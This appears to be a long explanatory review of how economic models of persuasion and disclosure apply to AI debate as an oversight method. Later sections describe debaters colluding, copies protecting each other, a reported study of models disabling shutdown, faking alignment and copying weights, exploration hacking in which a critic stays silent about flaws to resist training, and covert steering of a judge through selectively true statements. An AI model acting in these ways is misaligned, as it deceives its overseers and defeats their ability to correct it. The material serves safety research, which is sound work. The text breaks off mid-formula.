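Extra advisers can do harm. In a cheap-talk model by Thordal-Le Quement, a decision-maker pays to consult experts one after another, without knowing which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage further consultation, and the decision-maker can be worse off when more experts are available or when consulting them costs less.

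### Facts that nobody can forge

Interested parties may reveal all their evidence when they can withhold it but not alter it. Suppose a seller has a certificate grading a product from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. A sceptical buyer knows that the certificate exists and that the seller wants a high price. A seller with a 5 shows it. The remaining grades average 2.5, so a seller with a 4 does better by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then 2, after which silence implies a 1, so the buyer learns every grade without help from anyone else.

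A naive buyer takes silence to mean an average product, so sellers whose certificates show a 1 or a 2 keep quiet. A rival who has a copy and wants the buyer to think badly of the product will show the certificate in exactly the cases where the seller hides it.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied this kind of disclosure in general. A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between the parties. For a naive one, competition is not generally enough, although it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the example, the rival also needs the certificate, because the naive buyer still overpays if only the seller has it.

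### Paying people to look for evidence

In the certificate example, the evidence already exists. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to motivate people to find evidence when nobody can observe their effort and their pay can depend only on the decision.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a regulator can approve a product, ban it or do nothing. A search for evidence in favour succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and so does a search for evidence against. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the regulator does nothing. An investigator who gets a bonus whenever the regulator acts will earn it 30 per cent of the time with one search and 42 per cent with both, so the second search adds only 12 points. If the regulator instead hires an advocate for each side, and gives each a bonus only for a decision in their side's favour, searching raises each advocate's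 chance of a bonus from zero to 21 per cent.

The single investigator's bonus therefore has to be about 8.3 times the cost of a search, and each advocate's about 4.8 times. If searches succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the single investigator would earn a bonus less often by searching twice than by searching once, so no bonus would be large enough to motivate the second search. An investigator who found both pieces of evidence would also have a reason to hide one.

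This gives a reason to use debate even when there are no lies to expose. A single AI rewarded for reaching a clear conclusion has little reason to use computation looking for evidence that would make the conclusion less clear, while a critic has a strong reason to look for it.

### A prosecutor who designs the inquiry

Even when evidence cannot be forged, a party can mislead by choosing which evidence to produce. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and who must report the full results. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, while the judge wants to reach the right verdict and knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

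With no inquiry, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect inquiry leads to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor does best with an inquiry that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| Result of the inquiry | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminates the defendant | 30 | 30 | Convicted |
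| Clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | Acquitted |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, just enough for a judge who convicts at even odds. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, 30 of them mistaken. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the inquiry and draws the right conclusion from it, but she is still correct in only 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

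The only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs must average out to the original 30 per cent. Here she puts the probability of guilt at 50 per cent in 60 of 100 cases and at zero in the other 40, which averages to 30 per cent. A more demanding judge leaves much less room for this kind of persuasion. If she convicted only when at least 90 per cent sure, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most 0.3/0.9, or about 33 per cent, of cases, and only about three of those 33 defendants would be innocent.

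An AI that chooses which tests to run on its own code is in the prosecutor's position, even if it reports every result. In the model, the prosecutor chooses the inquiry before learning how it will turn out and cannot distort or hide the findings. A consultant who already knows the answer and can pick quotations after reading the whole text has more freedom than the prosecutor.

### Adding a defence lawyer

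Now suppose a defence lawyer wants acquittals and can order further tests. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the theory to several persuaders, each of whom can add to the judge's information but not remove any of it.

The defence could clear the 30 innocent defendants whom the inquiry incriminated, but it can do better by proving one of the guilty ones guilty. That leaves 59 defendants, 29 of them guilty, so each is guilty with probability 49.2 per cent and the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor can respond by clearing one innocent defendant, which leaves 29 guilty out of 58, and the judge again convicts them all. One side or the other always gains by revealing a little more, until nothing is left to reveal. The judge then convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 70 innocent ones.

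In the actual model, both sides choose their inquiries at the same time. An outcome is an equilibrium if, whichever belief the judge ends up with, neither side would gain by giving her more information. The prosecutor has nothing to gain if the judge is certain of innocence or puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent or more. The defence has nothing to gain if she puts it below 50 per cent or is certain of guilt. Both conditions hold only when she is certain of guilt or certain of innocence.

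This result depends on how the lawyers' payoffs vary with the judge's belief. In the example, the payoffs jump when her probability of guilt reaches 50 per cent. Suppose instead that each lawyer's payoff is proportional to the judge's final probability for that lawyer's side. Her final probability of guilt averages 30 per cent whatever tests anyone runs, so neither side gains from informing her. Every outcome is then an equilibrium, including one in which she learns nothing.

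Debate designers face the same choice between a sharp threshold and a graded score when they turn verdicts into rewards. Irving and colleagues worried that a win-or-lose verdict tempts the losing side to gamble, and a graded score removes that temptation. In this economic model, though, the parties reveal their information because the threshold is sharp. In Google DeepMind's training experiment, each debater's reward was its share of eight votes, which would be close to the proportional case if the judge model's votes tracked its probabilities.

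The comparison holds only for debaters who don't yet know which side the evidence favours, because Gentzkow and Kamenica assume the persuaders start without private information. Under any reward that rises with the judge's confidence, a debater who has already found a decisive quotation gains from showing it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's main results need several other assumptions. Tests must be free, and either side must be able to order any test, including one that duplicates or extends the opponent's. The judge must be able to process everything without effort, so that nobody can obscure a rival's evidence with useless messages. Gentzkow and Kamenica also point out that with two or more persuaders, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, even if all the persuaders would prefer the judge to know nothing, so the existence of this equilibrium alone is weak evidence about what the persuaders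 will do.

How much competing parties reveal depends on what information each can access, as well as on their rivalry. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each competitor can reveal information only about its own proposal. Competitors disclose more as their number grows, but disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many. A debater who can also investigate the opponent's answer puts that answer under much more scrutiny.

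In the laboratory experiment in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), people didn't carry the reasoning all the way to full disclosure. The experiment compared a single persuader with two who revealed information in turn. With a rival, the first persuader used noisy evidence less, the pair revealed more in total, and the decision-maker earned more.

### Which of these conditions an AI debate meets

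| Result | Opposed interests | Unforgeable evidence | Equal access to the facts | What the judge must work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No, they must be fairly close | No | No | How far to discount the adviser's bias |
| Disclosure by one party | No | Yes | No | What silence means |
| Disclosure by rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only what the facts show |
| Paid advocates | Yes | Yes | No, each searches for its own side | Only what the facts show |
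| Competition in persuasion | Yes, and payoffs must not be proportional to belief | Yes | Yes, either side can order any test | The right probability after every test |

A debate's reward rule gives the debaters opposed interests in the verdict, whatever else they may want. The debaters have nearly equal access to the facts when they are copies of one model and the critic can see the proposer's reasoning, but less equal access when only the proposer knows how it reached its answer.

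How hard the evidence is to forge depends on the task. Like the seller's certificate, a quotation that software has checked against the text, a program's output and a proof verified in Lean are all hard to forge. In a physics argument, the judge may be able to check only the last disputed step, and everything before it is closer to cheap talk.

The hardest condition for a debate to meet is that the judge interpret silence correctly, which requires knowing what the silent side could have shown. When a critic names no flaw in a short argument, it has probably found none, and the argument is probably sound. But a critic can't name the flaw in an obfuscated argument even if there is one, so the judge learns almost nothing from its silence. A judge who stops after one round, as some did in the New York University experiment, also can't tell whether a debater had no reply or no chance to give one.

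### A model made for debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a model in which the consequences of such conditions can be worked out exactly. The model represents the world as a long list of facts. Both debaters know all of them, while the judge knows only how likely each one is.

1. Each debater answers the question with a number between 0 and 1.
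2. They take turns revealing one fact each, for N rounds. They have no reason to lie about a fact, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it.
3. The judge updates her probability after each fact.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to her final probability wins, by the difference between the two distances.

Suppose the question is whether a spacecraft is ready to launch, which requires ten systems all to work. The judge gives each system a 50 per cent chance of working, but all ten do work, so the true answer is 1.

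In a debate of ten rounds, an honest debater can reveal one working system per round, and the judge ends up certain that the spacecraft is ready. The opponent can't prevent this, so 1 is the best answer for both debaters. Kovařík and Carey prove that debate favours the truth whenever the question depends on no more facts than there are rounds.

In a three-round debate, the honest debater reveals three working systems and the opponent mentions three facts irrelevant to the launch. The judge still doesn't know whether the other seven systems work, so the judge's probability that the spacecraft is ready is (1/2)^7, or about 0.8 per cent. Both debaters can predict this, so their best answer is 0.8 per cent, even though both know that the spacecraft is ready.

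The second debate goes wrong, even though no one lied, because the judge in the model treats the facts as if they had been picked at random and ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing them. A judge who considered what the debaters left out would notice that the opponent could have named a broken system in a single turn but never did. If she knew that the opponent had full information, she could conclude within three rounds that all ten systems work.

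Kovařík and Carey suggest that letting debaters make general claims, which they must then defend as real debaters do, would have a similar effect. If one debater claimed that all ten systems work, the other would have to name one that doesn't, and the judge would check only that system. The debate protocols in the complexity proofs rely on such claims, which Kovařík and Carey consider critical to debate's success.

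Other questions are hard even for a shrewd judge. If she must decide whether an odd number of ten systems work, knowing the state of nine still leaves her at 50 per cent, and no single fact would help either side. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an alarming fact that takes the honest one several turns to explain away, and repeating this until the debate runs out of time.

Limited time can also mislead a judge when each fact is independent evidence. Suppose the odds start even. Three facts favour "yes" and each multiplies the odds by four, while 30 facts favour "no" and each halves them. After three rounds the judge has heard three facts from each side and puts the odds at 64/8, or eight to one for "yes". All 33 facts together would put them at about 17 million to one for "no". The debate favours the side with the strongest few arguments, even when the evidence as a whole supports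 the other side.

The model also implies that if swapping the order in which optimal debaters speak would change the judge's final belief, the worst error at equilibrium is at least half the size of that change. But the absence of a change doesn't show that the judge's answer is accurate. In the three-round launch debate, the order makes no difference, and the answer is still almost completely wrong.

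### Competition among misaligned advisers

Debaters in these models care only about the verdict. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead studies AI advisers whose aims only partly overlap with the user's. In its example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies, and each system cares about the patient but also prefers its sponsor's drugs.

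Suppose two companies make all the drugs for a condition, and each sponsors an AI. Each AI values a prescription at the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if the drug comes from its sponsor. The average of the two values is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Adding the same 0.1 to every drug doesn't change the ranking, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor does. Collina and colleagues call this market alignment. In general, it requires that some weighted average of the AIs' aims, plus a constant, match the user's to within ε.

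Their simplest theorem shows why this is enough.

1. Suppose the AIs' strategies are in equilibrium, but the doctor does 0.05 worse than she would with full information.
2. Either AI could switch to telling her everything useful. She would then choose the best drug, no matter which AI had informed her.
3. The switch would raise her payoff by 0.05, and so would raise the average of the AIs' payoffs by 0.05. At least one AI would gain.
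4. That AI would switch, so the strategies were not in equilibrium after all.

With an error of ε, the doctor loses at most 2ε in any equilibrium. Suppose a third company makes a rival drug but has no AI in the market, so the average undervalues that drug by 0.1 compared with the others. The smallest possible ε is then 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1.

The theorem assumes that the companies fix how their AIs respond before the doctor uses them, and that she knows these rules and makes the best use of them. It also assumes that a single AI can convey everything she needs. In another version, she tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one, and the guarantee holds without assumptions about how information is distributed.

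To test market alignment, Collina and colleagues wrote a prompt to represent a person's ethical judgement and had a language model rephrase it 100 times to create imperfect copies. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted mixture of copies matched the original much better than the best single copy did. They found the same pattern with film ratings, and with opinion surveys answered by people and by language models. A mixture can cancel errors in different directions, but it can't remove an error that every company's AI has.

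Ordinary debaters don't satisfy this condition. One gains from a "yes" verdict and the other from a "no", whatever the truth is. Any average of their payoffs depends only on the verdict, while the judge's payoff depends on whether the verdict is right. The smallest possible ε is therefore 0.5, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. Competition among AIs that care somewhat about the user therefore needs a different argument from competition between AIs that care only about winning, which relies on evidence, access and the judge's skill.

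### Truthful reports from agents with unknown aims and abilities

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies the rules a developer could set for an AI without knowing its goals or capabilities. It starts from an asymmetry like the one in the certificate example. A capable model can fail a test on purpose, but a weak model can't pass a test that is beyond it.

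They use this to prove a revelation principle. Any outcome the developer can reach with some set of rules can also be reached with rules under which the AI does best by reporting its aims and abilities truthfully and then following instructions. The rules must also deter combined deviations, such as pretending to be weak to get looser restrictions and then misusing them.

One of their examples concerns sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. The developer sets a cap on the AI's actions, such as a spending limit, after seeing its test score. The AI's bias is how much further it would like to go than the developer wants. The ideal cap is the lower of the AI's capability and 1 minus its bias. The table applies two of their formulas for bias to a weaker and a stronger model.

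| | Ideal cap, capability 0.8 | Ideal cap, capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability (0.5 − 0.4 × capability) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bias rises with capability (0.4 × capability − 0.1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the stronger model gets the higher cap and has no reason to hide its ability. The weaker model has no reason to pretend either, because it can't exceed 0.80 under any cap. The developer does as well as if it knew everything about both. In the second row, the stronger model would underperform to get 0.78 instead of 0.70. The developer can then do no better than set a single cap for every model, so the test is useless. Whether a developer can elicit the truth therefore depends on how models' aims relate to their abilities, and nobody knows that relationship for future systems.

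Debaters, too, can pretend in only one direction. A critic can act as if it hasn't noticed a flaw, but it can't validly demonstrate a flaw that doesn't exist. Bergemann and colleagues describe three ways to use this kind of setting with several AIs at once.

- The developer can ask each AI about the others and score its answers for accuracy. If AIs of different types also hold different beliefs about one another, and rewards can be as large as necessary, the developer can bring about any outcome.
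- The developer can make one AI's reward depend on another's action. If their biases follow a sufficiently simple known pattern, this brings both close to what the developer wants.
- A weaker AI that can see a stronger one's bias can choose the stronger one's rewards from a menu. With the right menu, the stronger AI takes the best action even if the weaker AI has a bias of its own that the developer doesn't know.

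The third result is the most encouraging for scalable oversight because the weaker AI needs neither good aims nor knowledge of the right action. It does need an accurate view of the stronger AI's bias, for example from reading its reasoning. All the examples are deliberately simple, with aims that one number can describe. The theory shows only that the desired behaviour is one possible equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to later work to design rules that exclude other equilibria, including those in which the AIs collude.

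### What UK AISI asked economists

The Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million, gave a grant for the work by Bergemann and colleagues. UK AISI asks, in its list of problems for economists, under what assumptions debate protocols fail when AIs choose what to reveal to further their own objectives. The models above answer this for judges who follow Bayes's rule or depart from it in a known way, but not for a judge whose particular errors a debater has learned to exploit.

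Several of UK AISI's questions concern how an AI differs from a prosecutor or a seller. Economists usually treat a persuader's aims as fixed, but training changes an AI's aims in response to what it says. An AI that knows this might argue to protect its current aims, and UK AISI asks how that would change the game. It also asks whether a judge who knows that an AI is trying to deceive her could learn more by limiting the form of its messages. Debate designers already impose such limits by requiring short claims or verified quotations, but they have no theory of which limits help most.

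Most of the theory on debate models imperfect debaters by limiting their computation. UK AISI asks whether other accounts of bounded rationality would lead to different equilibria. One candidate is quantal response, in which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. Wu and Ye used it to explain why their persuaders didn't fully disclose what they knew, and Collina and colleagues used it to model a user who doesn't always pick the best action.

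The last group of questions is about collusion. Two AIs might be able to show each other their code or their reasoning, which would make their promises more credible than those of two lawyers. Standard equilibrium concepts may then be the wrong ones to use. UK AISI also asks what exactly it would mean for two AIs to be independent. This question is hard to avoid in self-play, where both debaters are the same model.

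## Interests a debater may have besides winning

The debate theorems assume that each debater wants the judge's verdict and nothing else. Developers choose the rewards, but they have less control over what a model wants after training on them, so a debater may acquire other aims. It may want to influence the judge on a different question, cooperate with its opponent, or come out of training unchanged. Holland and colleagues write the payoff of such a debater as

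(result of the debate) + λ × (success at the other aim),

where λ is zero or more and sets how much the other aim matters. The proofs cover only the case in which λ is zero. When it isn't, the danger depends largely on how much reward the debater must give up to pursue the other aim.

### Winning while telling the judge something else

Suppose Alice is debating Bob and has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which it is. She could point to rusted bolts, a design fault or heavier traffic than the engineers planned for. If she also wants the judge to blame the maintenance crew, she will talk about the bolts. Everything she says is true, and the verdict is correct. Bob has no reason to bring up the design fault, because it would only strengthen her case.

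The theorems guarantee a correct verdict, but they don't determine which true statements lead to it. Holland and colleagues study how much a debater can do with this freedom in the random-oracle protocol of 2023. In that protocol, Alice states the probability that a rater would say yes at each step of a long task, and Bob challenges estimates that look wrong. Besides winning, Alice wants to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question that the judge didn't ask.

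Let Δ be how far Alice shifts her estimates from the honest ones, and let T be the number of steps. The number d is about 150K, where the constant K measures how sensitive the task's result is to small changes in the raters' answers. Three results hold when Bob is honest.

- If Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the full task, done honestly, supports her claim. The same margin applies if she doesn't deviate at all.
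- If Δ is clearly above Bob's tolerance of 1/(2d), he almost always notices at the first step, and Alice almost always loses.
- The record of the debate reveals at least a constant times h × min(1, Δ²T) bits about the hidden question. Here h is the judge's initial uncertainty about it, which is one bit if both answers are equally likely.

The information grows with the square of the deviation, so if Alice halves her deviation, she needs four times as many steps to guarantee the same disclosure. The table applies these results to a task with K = 1.

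| Deviation | Alice's chance of winning | Steps until Δ²T reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4,800 | Within 1.3 points of the probability for the full task | 23 million |
| Just under 1/2,400 | Within 1.3 points of the probability for the full task | 5.8 million |
| 1/300 | At most about 51 per cent | 90,000 |
| 1/250 | At most about 1 per cent | 62,500 |

A deviation of 1/2,400 turns an estimate of 80 per cent into 80.04 per cent. Shifts this small reveal much only over millions of steps unless Bob challenges one of them, but a long computation can easily have that many steps. A more sensitive task requires more accurate estimates, which leaves Alice less room to deviate. If K is 10, the deviation has to stay below 1/24,000, and at that limit Δ²T takes about 576 million steps to reach 1.

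The theorem measures what someone could work out from everything the judge can see, whether or not the judge notices it. Even a single disputed estimate can reveal the answer, because in the paper's model its exact value usually shows which way Alice shifted it. A human judge might miss this, but an auditor or another AI system that knew her method could infer the answer. The result also assumes that the judge is uncertain about the hidden question and that the probability at every step lies between 1 and 99 per cent, since Alice has little room to shift an estimate when the answer is nearly certain.

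Most importantly, the theorem assumes that Alice already has the second aim. Holland and colleagues did not test whether trained debaters acquire such an aim, but they cite work by Hu and colleagues in which language models manipulated beliefs through their use of evidence, without making directly false claims.

### A check for steady drift

If Alice cares enough about the other aim, she will give up the extra reward a developer could offer for accurate estimates. Holland and colleagues instead let Bob challenge W consecutive estimates together, because a slight overestimate that looks like chance on its own no longer does when it is repeated over a long run. If Alice leans in one direction by at least 1/(d√W), her chance of winning falls to at most 1/150. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least three fifths of the time.

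The judge needs many human answers about one step for an ordinary challenge, and somewhat more than that about each of the W steps for a drift challenge. W must exceed 256 before the guarantee covers any deviations below 1/(16d), which barely affect Alice's chance of winning. By the paper's formula, when K is 1, a drift challenge covering 256 steps takes about 11 billion human answers, compared with about 20 million for an ordinary challenge. The ratio is about 560 for any K.

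The check also tests for only one pattern, a steady lean in the same direction. Holland and colleagues present it as a limit on the strategy they studied, and it doesn't guarantee that a transcript reveals nothing else. They suggest restricting who sees transcripts, shortening debates or reporting less precise numbers, but each would need its own analysis.

Any adviser who can choose what to say has this kind of influence, and an adviser without an opponent has more of it than a debater does. A judge who is about to blame the maintenance crew can hold a second debate about who was at fault, in which Bob would gain by mentioning the design fault. This is a good remedy when the judge knows that the second question matters, but it doesn't help if she has changed her mind about something without noticing.

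### Why opponents might cooperate

Collusion between debaters is a more direct threat because it can produce wrong verdicts. A zero-sum reward discourages it. If the two rewards always add up to one, any deal that raises Alice's average reward lowers Bob's by the same amount, so Bob should refuse to keep quiet about a flaw in her answer.

Rule changes that look reasonable can remove this protection. Suppose Bob sees a real flaw that is hard to explain. In this invented example, he wins 40 per cent of such debates if he says nothing. If he explains the flaw, he wins 38 per cent and loses 32 per cent, and the judge can't decide the remaining 30 per cent.

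| Reward for an undecided debate | Bob's average if silent | Bob's average if he explains | Alice's average if Bob is silent | Alice's average if Bob explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point each | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Nothing for either | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Under the second rule, both debaters do better if the judge never hears about the flaw. The developer may have meant the rule only to discourage confusing debates.

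*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes giving up the zero-sum reward. It reports that, in transcripts of competitive debates, debaters misused evidence, sounded overconfident and copied each other's arguments almost word for word. Under its alternative, debaters fill gaps in each other's arguments, look for errors in their own and state how confident they are, while software checks their quotations.

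These may be good instructions for cooperative models. But in the paper's theory, each debater's payoff is the amount of information its message adds about the right answer, and a developer who doesn't know the right answer can't reward debaters by that measure. The theory therefore assumes debaters already want to inform the judge, while the case for adversarial debate is meant to hold for debaters who don't.

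The debaters' goals may not be zero-sum even when their rewards are strictly zero-sum. Training rewards Alice for beating Bob, but the trained model may have learned a goal that both debaters can achieve.

### Copies of one model

Suppose that in self-play, a debater values its copy's reward at w times its own. If it receives a share *a* of the total reward, its payoff is

a + w(1 − a) = w + (1 − w)a.

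When w is zero, this is the ordinary zero-sum game. When w is 0.9, the debater has a tenth of the usual incentive to win, and when w is 1, it has none. Suppose exposing a lie would raise Bob's share by 0.3. He would stay silent only for some other benefit worth more than 0.3 to him if w is zero, or more than 0.03 if w is 0.9.

A model might value its copy's reward because it cares about systems like itself. It might also reason that its copy will make the same choice it does, so if it stays silent as Bob, Bob will stay silent when it plays Alice. The copies wouldn't need to exchange messages to reach this conclusion. UK AISI warns that AIs may coordinate in unexpected ways without communicating, which would make collusion harder to detect.

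Experiments outside debate suggest that some models act on another model's behalf. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026) reports that all eight models it tested acted to protect another model, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They put errors into their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to be aligned and copied model weights. They had been told only about their past interactions with the other model and had no instruction to protect it. The behaviour was stronger towards cooperative peers, but it also occurred when a model recognised its peer as uncooperative, as a debate opponent usually is.

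The effect on a debate would depend on the cause. Fortune (2026) reports several explanations from the researchers, including imitation of human behaviour, a general aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". An aversion to harm would affect a debate only if the model thought losing would harm its opponent. Solidarity could affect any debate in which the two models had a common interest against the judge. The study didn't test debaters, so it is evidence that w can be above zero in some situations, but little evidence of how large w would be in a debate.

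Using two unrelated models might reduce the debaters' common interests, but the models might lack the similar knowledge that prover-estimator debate relies on. They might also disagree about the odds, which is unlikely between copies with the same information. If Alice and Bob each expect to win 60 per cent of the time with an irrelevant emotional appeal and half the time with a careful argument, both will prefer the appeal. The judge then won't hear the careful argument, even though Alice and Bob can't both be right about their chances.

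### Repeated debates and outside stakes

A series of zero-sum debates can also leave room for a deal if one debater is more patient than the other. Suppose each win is worth 1 point when it happens. At the time of the first debate, Alice values a win in the second at 0.9 points and a win in the third at 0.81, while Bob values them at 0.5 and 0.25.

| Plan for three debates | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
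|---|---|---|
| Each wins half the time | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Bob wins the first, Alice wins the other two | 1.71 | 1.00 |

Both prefer the second plan, in which the deal determines the verdicts whatever the right answers are. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, found that players with different degrees of patience can both gain by trading payoffs over time, but that many of these trades can't survive at equilibrium, however patient the players are. The deal in the table can't survive at equilibrium either. After winning the first debate, Bob has no reason to throw the next two, because Alice can't punish him once the series ends.

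Deals are easier to keep when the series has no fixed end. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* studies zero-sum games that repeat without end and in which one player knows something the other doesn't. As both players become extremely patient, their payoffs sometimes approach the zero-sum result, but the paper gives examples with cooperative equilibria.

This threat seems small in ordinary self-play. Two copies are presumably equally patient, and if neither debater cares about any reward beyond the current debate, they have nothing to trade. The threat would matter more for systems that keep a memory and meet the same opponent for months.

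Debaters may also have a common interest in what happens after the verdict. Both might want the judge to run a certain program or give AI systems more freedom, and a small reward for winning may not outweigh that interest. Separating the debaters may be difficult in practice. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Those agents were working towards a common goal, which debaters with opposed rewards might lack.

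*The "AI Debate" Debate*, an online essay from 2020, suggests putting the human moderator in a sealed room and ending the debate when the moderator leaves. The result is final before anyone can act on what the debaters said, so a debater can't improve its score by persuading the moderator to go and run a program. This works for a debater that cares only about its score, but one that wants the program to run for other reasons still has a motive to persuade the moderator, no matter when the score becomes final.

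In all these cases of collusion, at least one debater could get more reward by breaking the deal. If Bob exposes Alice's lie even occasionally, he wins more often when he does, and training makes him more likely to do it again. A deal can therefore last only if the debaters hardly ever break it, or if training fails to reward them for breaking it. This is why the safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires evidence that the debaters have explored their options thoroughly.

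### Avoiding change by training

A debater might also want to keep its current aims or habits through training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a model that knows this could avoid trying behaviour it doesn't want to learn. This would be exploration hacking. In a September 2026 essay, Brown, Kirch and colleagues write that the term usually refers to a model that is aware of its training and strategically changes what it explores to influence the outcome.

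This breaks debate's assumption that each side plays its best move. Without any deal with the proposer, a critic might stay silent about a dangerous flaw it knows of in the proposer's answer, accepting a loss so that training doesn't turn it into a critic that reports such flaws. UK AISI includes this in its list of problems and suggests using models of players with imperfect memory to represent an AI that only partly understands its situation.

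A critic that stays silent about a flaw hurts its chance of winning less when the judge is weak. Suppose that before a strong judge, pointing out the flaw raises the critic's chance of winning from 10 to 95 per cent. A weak judge often misunderstands the objection and sometimes rejects the answer for unrelated reasons, so pointing out the flaw raises the critic's chance only from 40 to 60 per cent. Silence then lowers the chance of winning by 20 percentage points instead of 85. Because this difference is smaller and individual verdicts depend more on luck, measuring it with the same relative precision would take about 60 times as many debates.

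Delayed rewards add to the problem. A debate may contain many statements but produce only one verdict, which does not show which statements earned it. If the critic finally reports a flaw but loses because of a mistake two turns later, training may discourage both the report and the mistake. In a September 2026 experiment with small models, Brown and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the removal of deliberate underperformance. However, they attributed the effect of length mainly to lessons not carrying over between topics, rather than to collusion or skilful concealment.

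Debate can shorten the wait for a reward as well as lengthen it. Brown and colleagues point out that an AI research agent might take hundreds of actions before it learns whether its method worked. A developer could reward the agent much sooner by holding a debate about each action.

### Whether training removes costly aims

The main reason to doubt that such aims would last is that pursuing them lowers the debater's reward. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains why training might at least partly solve the problem of models deliberately performing badly. Training makes models perform well on whatever the developer measures, so a model that underperforms on purpose should lose the habit. Training can easily correct a critic that keeps losing debates it could win, as long as the critic sometimes tries the better move.

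Training corrects behaviour, however, and the same behaviour can serve different aims. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, another online essay, compares a model that is nice with one that only pretends to be. Both act alike in training and earn the same reward, so training has almost no way to favour the nice one. A debater that wants to protect its aims could likewise play every training debate to win and act on those aims only later.

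Training is even less likely to remove Alice's hidden aim in the bridge debate, because she can pursue it immediately with almost no effect on her chance of winning. When her deviation is below 1/(16d), training on the verdicts has hardly anything to correct. The drift check helps by penalizing some of those deviations. By contrast, a critic that conceals flaws loses debates from the start because of its silence, and a developer can make it lose more of them by improving the judge.

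Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* treats critics that hold back as an important special case. It proposes training them hard on flaws people have planted or already know about, so that the developer can tell when a critic has missed one. It also suggests training a varied group of models on the best behaviour any of them finds, so that one model reporting a flaw would be enough to teach the rest.

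Both remedies make silence harder to maintain, but neither rules it out. A varied group helps only if at least one member reports the flaw. For planted flaws to help, the critic must also learn to report flaws that nobody knows about, and a critic that could recognise the planted ones could report only those.

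## Imitating stronger debaters by sampling and selection

Training debaters is expensive, and when a run goes badly, it can be hard to tell whether the debate rules or some detail of the training caused the problem. Many researchers therefore use an existing model to imitate a debater trained to win. They either instruct the model to win or sample many arguments from it and keep the one a judge rates most convincing.

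### Telling a model to win

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a model an answer and prompted it to argue for that answer "regardless of whether or not you think it is true". Researchers who know the right answer can have the same model argue for it in some debates and against it in others, then compare how often the model wins on each side.

The comparison is fair only if the model lies as well as it tells the truth, and developers have trained most available models to be truthful. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* made each debater argue from a fixed general view, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed, because the researchers feared that the two sides would drift towards the same position in different words. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue better for what they already believe. A model told to defend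 something it considers false therefore argues less well, and the honest side's results against it look better than they would against a debater that had learned to lie well.

### How much more the truth earns

Prompting a model to argue both sides also lets researchers measure the incentive to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the gap between a truthful adviser's score and a lying one's the agent score difference. For their results they used squared errors instead of logarithms, which avoids infinite scores and simplifies the difference to

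D = 2(p_T − p_F),

where p_T is the judge's probability for the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, and p_F the same probability when it argues for a falsehood.

The judge's accuracy can be misleading. In a test on grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would be right just as often, even though D would be zero because a lie would have earned the model the same reward.

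| Rules | D | p_T − p_F |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Letting the judge question a lone adviser greatly reduced the advantage of arguing for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation made their judge, GPT-4o-mini, easier to manipulate. Debate's lead over the unaided judge is much smaller, because the judge could already answer many of these questions.

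They also model how an agent would respond to the incentive. It argues for the truth with probability

e^(D/β) / (1 + e^(D/β)),

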